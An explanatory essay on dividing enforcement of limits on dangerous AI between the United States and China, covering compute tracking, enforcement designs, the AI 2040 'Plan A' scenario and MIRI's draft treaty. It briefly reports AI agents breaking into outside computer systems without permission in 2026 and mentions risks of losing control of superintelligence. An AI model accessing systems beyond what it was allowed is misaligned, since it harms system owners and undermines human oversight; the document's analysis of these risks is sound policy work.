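# Dividing AI enforcement between the United States and China by bloc

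## The problem of policing AI projects when the two leading powers are rivals

Dividing AI enforcement by bloc is one possible design for an agreement between the United States and China on dangerous AI. The two governments would first agree that certain AI projects must stop, stay below some limit or run only under license. Each would then police the companies, data centers and chip sales in its own bloc, and be accountable to the other for the result. The main alternative is joint enforcement, which would require the two to share intelligence and act together while competing over the same technology. So far they have not agreed to either design.

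Advanced AI models could help people mount cyberattacks or design biological weapons, some researchers fear systems that nobody can control, and in 2026 AI agents broke into outside computer systems without permission. The question here is who would police AI projects if the United States and China agreed to restrict them, not whether these dangers justify a ban or a license. Below, *covered project* means any training run, model or computing facility that the two countries have agreed to stop, limit or license.

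### What there is to police

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American examples, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese ones. To train a model, a developer runs a vast number of calculations on text, code and other data to find useful values for the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights. This takes thousands of specialized chips working together. Some developers own their chips, while others rent them from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centers and sells computing time to customers who may be in another country. Google is both a frontier developer and a cloud provider, and it holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Carnegie Endowment researchers Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) in *The Compute Coalition*.

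The chips come from a long supply chain. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the leading ones. TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. At several of these steps, one or two companies do nearly all the advanced work. China is building its own supply chain. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is hardly a neutral judge, said in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that he thinks China's chain is probably many years behind.

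*Compute* is the usual shorthand for the chips and the data centers that house them. A government that wanted to control AI could also target the other ingredients, but they are harder to control. Researchers change employers and take their ideas with them. A finished model is a file that a thief can copy, and once a developer has published the weights, they can't be recalled. Chips, by contrast, are physical, expensive and power-hungry, so a large data center is hard to hide from the power company or from satellites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that by December 2025 OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips on more than 200 megawatts.

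The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose researchers argue for a worldwide halt to the race for superintelligence. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out how governments could find existing chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, monitoring of power consumption, short-notice inspections, whistleblowers and espionage. New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. A government with leverage over those factories can trace each batch as it leaves and influence who gets the next one.

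Finding a chip is much easier than knowing what it is being used for, however. The same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, and Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to tell the difference. A limit on computing power also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. A training run of a size that seems harmless today may not be harmless in three years. Delay makes enforcement harder too, because hardware spreads and supply-chain bottlenecks loosen.

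### Why a limit on two countries may not hold

If only the United States stopped its developers, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, but nothing bound the rest of the world, the halt would last until the next closest developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years". Both figures are estimates of the time a follower would need to reach the present frontier. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much further it is from there to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

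These numbers are rough. The researchers cite a November 2025 comparison of models by Artificial Analysis, a firm that scores AI systems on common tests. They also seem to assume that the followers would carry on at their old pace, but the pace might fall or rise. A company that learns by imitating the leader would slow down once there was nobody to imitate, but engineers and investors idled by a ban in two countries would have good reason to move to a third. The six-month estimate of the American lead is also disputed. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the lead was at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He offered no evidence, but if he is right, a lone American pause would last two or three times as long as MIRI's researchers think. The order of the two estimates seems more reliable than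 their size. A halt by both powers should last longer than a halt by one, but only until others catch up if nothing restrains them.

Who might come third depends a good deal on where the compute is. The United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 percent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That leaves roughly a fifth for China and all other countries combined. These shares measure location, not ownership, and American companies also run data centers abroad. Several rich American allies have very little compute. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major concentrations of AI chips in operation, and all the large sites reported across Europe appear to have less computing power combined than a single complex that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

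On those figures, a third country would struggle to reach the frontier soon, but that could change quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centers in 2026. They estimate that a large project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and about 22 in the United Arab Emirates (before any delay from the war in Iran). MIRI's researchers expect a halt by the two powers to last about that long. A government with money and electricity could therefore build a large facility in that time if it could buy the chips. Most potential sellers are subject to US control or depend on US allies, and China hopes to become a supplier too. How long the halt lasts thus depends partly on what the two powers let other countries buy.

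Scher and colleagues draw a similar lesson. They object to a bargain that binds only the United States and China, though they think the two powers are enough to begin with. They expect that a coalition containing both could bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions on those that hold out.

### Restraint, verification and enforcement

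An announcement that two governments have "agreed on AI" can mean several things, including restraint, verification and enforcement. *Restraint* means that a power limits itself. *Verification* means that the other power confirms it has done so. *Enforcement* means that somebody stops a violator by shutting a facility, withdrawing a license, cutting off chips or imposing sanctions.

Rival governments can agree to restraint without a way to verify or enforce it. After Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent announced that both had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government has publicly explained how this would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even an agreement that can be verified may lack enforcement. Under the nuclear arms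 treaties of the late Cold War, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, but inspectors who found more missiles than a treaty allowed could only report them, and their government could then protest or withdraw from the treaty.

Private companies own most AI chips and train most AI models, whereas governments own their missiles and can limit them largely through their own orders. A government that promises to keep AI below a limit is therefore promising to police at least its own firms. For the limit to hold worldwide, someone must also police firms in other countries.

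### Four ways to share the work

One power could police AI projects alone. The nearest existing example is the American system of export controls, which restricts the chips China may buy and, increasingly, the chips Chinese companies may rent elsewhere. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. This kind of enforcement doesn't require trust in the other side, but it also gets no help from the other side, which sees it as a rival's weapon and has good reason to evade it. Export controls also don't limit the developers of the country that imposes them.

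Under *joint enforcement*, the two powers would share intelligence, decide together which projects break the rules, and act together against them anywhere. MIRI's draft agreement, which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, tends toward this approach. Joint action could reach almost every country, and neither power could easily use the rules against the other. But each would have to reveal some of its intelligence to the other, and a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could stall a decision about a data center.

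Under *divided enforcement*, the United States and China would each police AI projects within its own *sphere*, meaning the territories, firms and supply chains it takes responsibility for. Each is the *leading power* in its sphere. American officials would police American and allied companies, and Chinese officials would police Chinese companies and those of China's partners, so neither country would need to admit the other's agents to its companies' sites. This requires less cooperation between the two rivals, but it may create other problems. Allies may refuse to take orders, and a leading power may be tempted to go easy on its own national champions. Chips, customers and models also cross between spheres, and some states with large ambitions in AI belong to neither.

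The last possibility is an international body with its own inspectors. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities in its member states. Such a body would give smaller countries a voice, and neither power would have to rely on its rival's word. But the agency has no police force, so when it finds a violation, it can report the case to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. An AI agency modeled on it could take over much of the verification, but the two powers would still have to decide whether anyone stops a violator.

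These arrangements can be combined. An international body might inspect while each power enforces at home, or the two powers might divide the routine work and act jointly only against a project outside both spheres.

### Where relations stood in late 2026

By November 2026 Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents. The talks grew out of trade diplomacy. On September 24 China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also negotiate over tariffs, led the dialogue.

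Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and both governments then published what he and Trump had agreed. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a further exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), lists the same dialogue, November date and channel, but uses "artificial" rather than "super". Neither account includes a commitment to limit projects, admit inspectors or police anyone. Trump told reporters, in remarks CBS News carried, that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its technology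 to China.

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, and added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. A few days later the channel was still not working, and the governments were relying on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reporting carried in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

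An accord that the State Department announced on November 15 commits the United States and nine partners, among them Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. A Chinese spokeswoman replied that Beijing opposed closed, exclusive groupings. New American chip rules came out the next day. So both sides were still preparing to compete when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, but the two leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was to follow on November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a preview by the Taiwanese news site UDN.

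VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. Even the alert channel will need some domestic policing before it can work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

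## What divided enforcement is and which proposals come near it

Even a warning channel, as Triolo pointed out, depends on each government first making its own companies report to it. Divided enforcement would extend that arrangement from reporting accidents to stopping projects, and each government would have to answer to the other for the results. Washington and Beijing have agreed to no such arrangement, so its design can only be inferred from its purpose. It would need a shared list of covered projects, a rule assigning each project to a sphere, a duty to act, a duty to report the results, and a consequence for failure.

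### The five parts

The list is a rule that American and Chinese officials could apply separately and get the same answer. Scher and colleagues base theirs on the amount of arithmetic in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). They would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs above 10²². A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at about 40 percent of their theoretical speed, would need roughly a month for 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover runs well below the frontier. Such a limit is easy to write down, but it has to fall as algorithms improve, and the two powers would have to agree on each cut. A limit on what a model can do would need revising less often, but each government would then depend on the other's tests, which are partly a matter of judgment.

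The two governments have named one shared concern, which is keeping powerful AI models away from non-state actors. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent told CNBC that they would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly for this purpose, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Each government could pursue that aim at home by requiring its developers to guard their models. The two governments would still have to decide whether publishing a model's weights breaks that rule.

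The assignment rule, whose problems are discussed below, decides which power must deal with a given project. That power then has a duty to stop, limit or license the project by a deadline. A promise of "best efforts" would be too weak, because it would excuse almost any failure. The power also needs the legal means to act, and China may have a head start. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models. If he is right, the United States has more law to write than China, although a rule that makes companies register their models doesn't by itself show that officials would close a favored company's largest data center.

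Divided enforcement also involves a duty to report. A useful report would identify the project, describe what investigators found and did, and include some evidence. The governments would also have to agree on which cases to report, and experts already disagree about this for the much simpler incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A secret training run may involve neither unauthorized access nor serious harm until somebody uses the finished model, so reports under divided enforcement would have to cover projects that have harmed nobody yet.

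Finally, there has to be some response when a power fails to enforce the rules in its bloc. The other power could complain and set a deadline, cut off trade, or act against the project itself, though this last step would end the division of labor. It could also stop enforcing the rules in its own bloc, but that is an awkward penalty when it means permitting a project it believes to be dangerous. The obvious thing for the United States to withhold is chips. Sheehan, however, warns against letting AI talks become a place where China offers more safety in return for looser export controls. Similarly, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP, in a story carried by TAG24, that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. This may be good advice for a dialogue, but it would be hard to follow in an enforcement agreement because Washington would be setting aside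 its most useful penalty.

### Which power answers for which project

Suppose a Chinese company rents American-designed chips in a data center in Malaysia and starts a prohibited training run. If enforcement were assigned by the data center's location, the case would go to whichever power has taken responsibility for Malaysia, if either has. If it were assigned by who owns or directs the developer, the case would go to China. If it were assigned by whose technology is in the chips, the case would go to the United States.

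Location is the easiest rule to apply. A large data center can't move, both powers can find it, and the government of the country where it stands can cut the electricity or send in the police. The rule also assigns most of the world's compute without any dispute about allies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts China's share at about 15 percent, compared with the American three-quarters. If both shares are roughly right as a matter of location, the two powers together could police nine-tenths of the total within their own territory. The remaining tenth is still a lot of chips, given that a thousand of them could exceed the limit in a month. To cover it by location, the two powers would have to divide other countries between them, and each would then depend on governments it doesn't control.

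Assigning projects by ownership avoids dividing the world by territory. Beijing would be responsible for Chinese developers wherever they rent chips, and Washington for American ones. A government can fine a company based at home, revoke its licenses or arrest its managers. Acting against the company's rented machines abroad is harder, because the host government has to cooperate or the company has to obey. A company's nationality can also be unclear. TAG24 mentions that Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent tool with Chinese founders. The Chinese government treated the founders' origin as a reason to keep control, while Meta thought it could buy the business. If one power polices more strictly than the other, a company has some incentive to change its nationality. A French or Emirati developer belongs to neither power under this rule, unless it has also been assigned to one power's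 sphere.

A technology rule would reach into almost every country, since most leading chips depend on American designs and on factories and machines in countries allied to the United States. It is unworkable as a general rule because it would make Washington responsible for Chinese data centers full of Nvidia chips, which Beijing wouldn't allow and Washington probably wouldn't want. It is more promising outside the two powers' own territory, where a supplier can threaten to withhold the next shipment from a customer that breaks the limits. That threat does little about chips already installed, which generally keep running without the supplier's permission. The American threat will also weaken as China learns to make and export better chips.

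Negotiators would probably have to rank the rules. They might assign projects by location within the two powers' own borders, by ownership elsewhere, and by technology where those two rules don't settle the matter. China would then be responsible for the run in Malaysia. Any ranking leaves *boundary cases*, which are covered projects whose owner, location, chips or customers link them to both spheres or to neither. Rules that overlap would be safer than rules that leave gaps, because two responsible powers may duplicate work or quarrel, but a project that neither is responsible for continues.

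### Parallel regulation and older spheres of influence

The United States and China can each police dangerous AI at home without any obligation to the other. Sheehan recommends this for the present and calls it "AI safety in parallel". Each country would act, whatever the other does, because it thinks the risks threaten its own security. The governments would exchange warnings and testing methods, and learn how well the other understands the dangers. Sheehan regards a binding agreement as a bonus, and he thinks an enforceable one is probably impossible for now.

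The same official act can be parallel regulation or part of divided enforcement. If a Chinese regulator shuts down a training run in Shenzhen because Beijing fears it, that is parallel regulation. If Beijing has promised Washington that it will shut down such runs and must show that it has done so, the shutdown is part of divided enforcement. The difference matters when a government changes its mind, because it can relax a purely domestic rule without breaking a promise to the other power.

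Sheehan objects to promises of this sort. He argues that making AI safe is a complex and changing problem, and that a government that works on it only as a concession to another country will do it half-heartedly. That seems right for tasks that call for judgment, such as deciding whether a new model could help someone design a pathogen. The argument is less persuasive for shutting down a run that exceeds a fixed limit, because switching off a data center works whatever the motive. But finding the run takes willing effort, and a reluctant regulator can look in the wrong places.

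Parallel regulation might also supply some of what divided enforcement needs. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), points to measures emerging separately in Washington, Beijing, Brussels, Seoul and Abu Dhabi, including a shared list of extreme risks, a compute threshold, testing before release and incident reporting. It compares them with civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where countries began with narrow practical steps and built larger systems later. If the measures converge, Washington and Beijing would have much of a common list and the beginnings of a reporting system. They would still need to decide which of them is responsible for a project in Malaysia, and what happens if the responsible power does nothing.

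A *sphere* of influence traditionally meant a region where a great power claimed political control, or at least the right to keep its rivals out. In October 1944 Churchill and Stalin met in Moscow and wrote down percentages of influence over Romania, Greece and their neighbors, without consulting those countries. A sphere for AI enforcement would be much narrower. The leading power would take on a duty concerning one class of projects but get no say over a host country's elections, alliances or trade. The host country's officials could close the projects under their own law.

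In practice, the two kinds of sphere could merge. If Washington is responsible for a data center in another country, it has a reason to demand access to the site, new local laws and perhaps a permanent office there. Taiwan would be the most delicate case. Someone has to police its factories, which make most of the leading chips, but Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would be very unlikely to sign a document that placed it in an American sphere. Negotiators might avoid this problem by assigning the factories according to the technology they use, without mentioning the territory.

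### A suspected training run in an allied country

A hypothetical data center in a country allied to the United States has 20,000 H100 chips. Its owner has declared that the chips are used only to answer customers' questions, but has begun training a new model on them. At the speed assumed above, the run passes the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a day and a half and would take around five months to reach 10²⁶. Hardly any procedure could stop the run before it passes the limit, but a quick one could stop it before it goes far beyond. A Chinese intelligence agency notices an odd pattern of electricity use and intercepts a message that seems to confirm the training.

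Under joint enforcement, Beijing takes its suspicion to a joint US-Chinese office. It probably has to reveal part of the intercept, because American officials won't act against an ally on an unexplained hint. The Americans add chip sales records and whatever the ally has told them. In sharing this evidence, each side learns something about what the other can detect. The two governments then decide together whether to demand an inspection, and either can block it. If they agree, a mixed team visits the site, so the ally must admit Chinese inspectors. When the team finds the run, the two powers tell the ally to stop it. If the ally's authorities don't shut it down, both powers cut off chips and services. Beijing can rely on its own inspectors to confirm the result.

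Under divided enforcement, Beijing sends Washington a notice that names the site, the suspected breach and the date by which it expects an answer. It can withhold the intercept behind its suspicion, although a vague notice is easier to dismiss. American officials consult the chip seller, the cloud provider and the ally's government, then decide alone whether the site is a covered project. If it is, they press the ally to close it, and the ally's regulator or police do so. Chinese officials do not visit the site, but Washington tells Beijing what it found and did.

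Beijing now has to decide whether to believe the report. A satellite might show that the whole site has shut down, but if the owner has only stopped training and gone back to serving customers, the building will look much as it did before. Beijing has the same difficulty judging whether Washington is honest when it replies that there was never any training. It may also be tempted to send notices about harmless sites to see what Washington reveals in reply. An outside check, which is a way for one power to judge the other's policing without taking part in it, would help with both problems.

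Who finds the run first also matters. If American agencies do, Beijing might learn of it only from a periodic report after the closure, or never. Under joint enforcement, American officials could still be tempted to keep quiet, but they would have to hide the case from Chinese colleagues who work on the same files.

In both versions, the ally's own police carry out any raid. Almost any arrangement would rely on local authorities for this, because neither power is likely to let the other's agents use force on its territory or its allies'. The versions differ in who sees the evidence, who can block a decision and who has to rely on someone else's account of the outcome.

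Sharing evidence also risks teaching both governments how to build prohibited AI. In a forum discussion of a proposal by AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, one commenter wanted Chinese officials and researchers to be constantly present in American AI labs and vice versa. Another replied that if a lab then discovered a much more efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it, and each could use it in secret. A mixed team that raids a prohibited project may likewise bring the project's methods back to both governments. Under divided enforcement, only one government would learn them. This limits the spread but gives the other power another reason for suspicion, since Washington, for example, might shut down an ally's project and keep what it found.

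### Plan A

Plan A is the course recommended in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The researchers recommend the plan but do not predict it. Individual contributors put the chance of anything like it happening at 3 to 15 percent, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026), a consultant's summary written with the help of AI and checked against the original by a person.

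Part of the plan clearly divides enforcement, with no single world regulator. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, the plan is summarized as each country regulating its own companies while everyone else can verify what they are doing. The companies would keep training models, under a ceiling on capabilities that both powers raise at the same rate.

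In the scenario Hamamoto describes, the arrangement begins in 2029. The owners of large data centers and their suppliers publicly declare their main purchases and sales, starting with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100s or the equivalent. Analysts in many countries compare the lists, and each power sends inspectors to the other's facilities. All new training stops. Companies can keep running existing models, but each side fits the other's data centers with devices that confirm no new training is taking place. By the end of the year, each power is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute. Within a year, the tracing covers every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world total, or about 2,800 H100s. This threshold isn't excessively low, because a company of that size could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about ten days.

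In Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the chip supply. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a personal account by a contributor to the scenario, says the two countries would tell chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors to check. They would then move nearly all chips, old and new, into licensed data centers, and each country could inspect the other's. The project estimates that the two could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, but nobody has carried out such a search.

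Of the five parts of divided enforcement, Plan A includes a common limit and the assignment of companies to their own governments. It replaces the duty to report with mutual inspection, since reports are less necessary when the other side's inspectors are already on site. The consequence for failure is far more drastic than a trade penalty. The scenario calls it mutually assured compute destruction, after the Cold War doctrine in which either side could destroy the other if attacked. In Hamamoto's account, China builds its new data centers in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapses, the Americans and Canadians move to seize the Chinese facilities, and China destroys the chips to keep the United States from getting them. The same happens in reverse in Mongolia. A power that breaks the agreement therefore loses much of its compute. Another version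 gives each power a switch that can disable the other's data centers.

This placement is almost the reverse of enforcement by location. Under Plan A, a data center's ownership determines who polices it, so Chinese regulators would oversee the Chinese-owned data center in Canada. The plan puts that data center in an American ally's territory, where China couldn't defend it, to deter cheating.

Under Plan A, the two governments would also cooperate much more closely than the phrase "each country regulates its own companies" suggests. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he imagines hundreds of officials on each side staying in constant contact after a treaty is signed, as American and Soviet staffs did during the Second World War, even while the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project. Plan A therefore falls some way toward joint enforcement, since it divides the regulation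 of companies but shares almost everything needed to check it.

#### Who decides, and who gets a say

Plan A covers chips in detail but says little about how the two governments would settle a disagreement. Suppose Chinese inspectors think an American company's training method is dangerous and American regulators think it's fine. In the scenario, such questions depend on what most countries think, weighted by their bargaining power. Governments already quarrel this way. An agreement normally gives them something better, such as a panel, a vote or a deadline, so that they don't have to settle each dispute by threats. The gap is more serious here because the final threat is the destruction of a large part of both economies. A government might hesitate to sign without knowing which steps come before that.

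The project's members say they debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. They think that open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why either power would expect to be treated fairly in a dispute. Kokotajlo's wartime staffs partly address this, since officials who talk every day can settle many small matters before they grow. But the wartime allies had a common enemy whose defeat both could recognize, while the United States and China would be arguing over whether a danger exists.

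Divided enforcement reduces the number of joint decisions but doesn't eliminate them. The United States wouldn't need Chinese approval to close an American project, but the two governments would still have to agree on changes to the list, who is responsible for a boundary case, and whether a report is good enough. A design with no procedure for settling those questions would have a milder form of Plan A's weakness.

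Friedman argues more broadly, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. He also notes that the project's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48 percent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. That is a high risk for a plan with inspectors, monitoring devices and a severe penalty. A looser agreement wouldn't necessarily fail sooner. Each government would have less to resent because less would be demanded of it, but it would also see less of what its rival was doing and might lose patience over a mere suspicion.

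Alexander calls the other countries in the plan "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", which would follow the rules in return for data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth. He adds that even this arrangement isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI on its own, and he describes the places outside the two powers where chip companies operate as "client states kept on very short leashes". Other countries do better in Hamamoto's account of the scenario itself, in which most of the world joins a body called the Consortium by the end of 2029. The United States gets 35 percent of compute and robots, China gets 20 percent and everyone else gets 45 percent, with most of that last share going to nuclear powers and to countries that have data centers or chip factories.

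Those countries might not accept divided enforcement. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that middle-sized powers build frontier models together, and argues that they can and that their sovereignty depends on it. The present distribution of compute favors Alexander's view of what such countries can do today, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would agree to give up. Under divided enforcement, a leading power would need most of the countries in its sphere to agree to that.

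### The joint end of the scale

MIRI's draft agreement is closer to joint enforcement than Plan A is. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would set shared limits on the scale of training and on dangerous AI research, and would jointly verify that members keep them. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties don't trust one another. National authorities would still have many tasks, such as searching for chips on their own territory.

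Research is much harder to divide by sphere than computing because a better algorithm, unlike a training run, may not be tied to a building, an owner or a set of chips. Once a scientist in one sphere publishes it, developers in the other can use it. MIRI's researchers propose stopping the most dangerous lines of research, whereas the AI Futures Project proposes making almost all research public, so that outsiders could spot unsafe methods and nobody could get far ahead. Either policy would have to be much the same in both spheres to work. For example, if Washington suppressed a method but Beijing allowed its publication, the suppression would achieve little.

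The two countries may also reach Plan A by a more divided route than the scenario describes. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to 80,000 Hours. He argues that Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so slowing the Americans would slow the Chinese too. Hamamoto lists measures that the project has since suggested for the first stage, including a temporary pause on improving frontier models and a rule that companies spend perhaps 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers. At that point the two countries would have parallel regulation, which would become divided enforcement only if China matched the American limits and each government then owed the other proof.

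Neither Plan A nor MIRI's draft leaves a power to rely on its rival's reports alone. *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, includes shorter scenarios in which Washington tries something other than Plan A. In those scenarios, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, the United States won't let China verify American compliance, China finds that unacceptable, and the two end up racing or fighting. The researchers invented these scenarios, so they are evidence of what the researchers expect, not of what Beijing would do. A Chinese government that feared losing the race might settle for less than full inspection. Still, if the researchers are right, China would reject divided enforcement because it keeps the other side's inspectors out, which is one of the design's main attractions.

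## Which kinds of trust each arrangement needs

If the Chinese government demanded access to American data centers, it would show that it didn't trust American officials to police them. If Washington refused, it would probably be because it suspected the inspectors of spying. Dividing enforcement by bloc would reduce the fear of spying but increase the fear of lax policing, so it doesn't obviously require less trust overall.

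Trust here means confidence that a partner will behave well in matters that nobody can check in time. Good monitoring reduces the need for it. Under the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, Washington and Moscow relied on intensive monitoring with specially designed equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a similar treaty for AI. But a government has to let the monitors in, so some trust has to come first. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, the major powers need at least enough trust to agree on how to verify each other's compliance. The paper proposes that they begin by exchanging information, such as the locations of their major AI data centers.

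### Five expectations about a partner

A government that polices AI alongside a rival has to trust the rival not to exploit the intelligence or access it receives, abandon an operation midway, or use enforcement as a pretext to coerce other countries and expand its influence. The government also has to trust the rival to judge danger in much the same way and to police diligently.

The United States and China can enforce the law together, at least when the stakes are much lower than they would be for AI. In May 2026, China's Ministry of Public Security announced the first joint operation by Chinese, American and Emirati police (Gökce, 2026, *China, US, UAE police carry out 1st joint operation in Dubai*). They closed nine fraud centers and arrested 276 people. The fraudsters had feigned romance online to talk victims into fake cryptocurrency investments.

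#### Exploitation

Joint enforcement carries a serious risk of exploitation because shared evidence and mixed inspection teams can reveal a power's secrets. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposal, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that extensive transparency could speed technology transfer between competing states.

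Iraq in the 1990s shows that such fears can be reasonable. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) recounts how the CIA infiltrated the United Nations teams searching Iraq for banned weapons and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but Saddam Hussein kept obstructing the inspectors. They had good reason to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but they could also have learned there how his guards protected him.

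Divided enforcement removes most of this risk, since neither power has to hand over its sources or let in the other's agents. But a notice about a suspicious site still reveals that someone is watching it, and a report on a closed project may reveal how far the project had got. Ali reports in *Dubai Police-led global sting nets 276 in fraud crackdown* that the police in Dubai shared intelligence in real time, but information about romance scams is much less valuable to a rival's military than information about AI projects.

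#### Abandonment

If the United States and China jointly cut off chips to a country that hosts a covered project, Beijing might resume sales after a quarrel over tariffs. By then Washington would have offended the host, lost trade and revealed some of what it knows, and the project would continue. Wu Xinbo, who heads the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, says that police cooperation suffers when Washington takes a harder line on China, according to Global Times' *“前所未有”！涉及中国，FBI局长最新表态* (2026). He adds that it has recently recovered and grown from exchanging information to limited joint operations. The Dubai police closed the centers in a single phase, which left little time for anyone to withdraw, but sanctions against a determined government might have to last for years.

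Divided enforcement removes most of this risk too, because neither power's operations depend on the other's. American officials could finish closing a site in Canada even if China had just recalled its ambassador. But dividing the work does not prevent one power from quitting the whole agreement after the other has shut down its own projects.

#### Pretext

A power with the authority to close dangerous AI projects could also close harmless ones that compete with its own companies, or demand favors for leaving a data center alone. Under joint enforcement, each power could veto the other's abuses if it noticed them.

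Divided enforcement takes away that veto, but it also keeps each power's officials out of the other's territory. Each power therefore needs less trust for its own security at home, but more elsewhere. If Washington closed a Chinese-built data center in a country where both powers seek influence, Beijing would have to believe that Washington acted for AI safety and not to drive out Chinese business. The countries in each sphere would be more exposed than either power, because the leading power would decide alone when to act against them.

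#### Shared judgment of danger

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. It predicts that this will encourage rivals to share solutions, much as the United States shared information during the Cold War about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But governments that both fear a catastrophe can still disagree about which projects might cause one.

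*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of how much depends on a government's risk estimates. An American government is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead if the United States stops, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, accepting a 10 percent risk to avoid a 20 percent one. If it put the risk of losing control at 30 percent, it would stop by the same reasoning.

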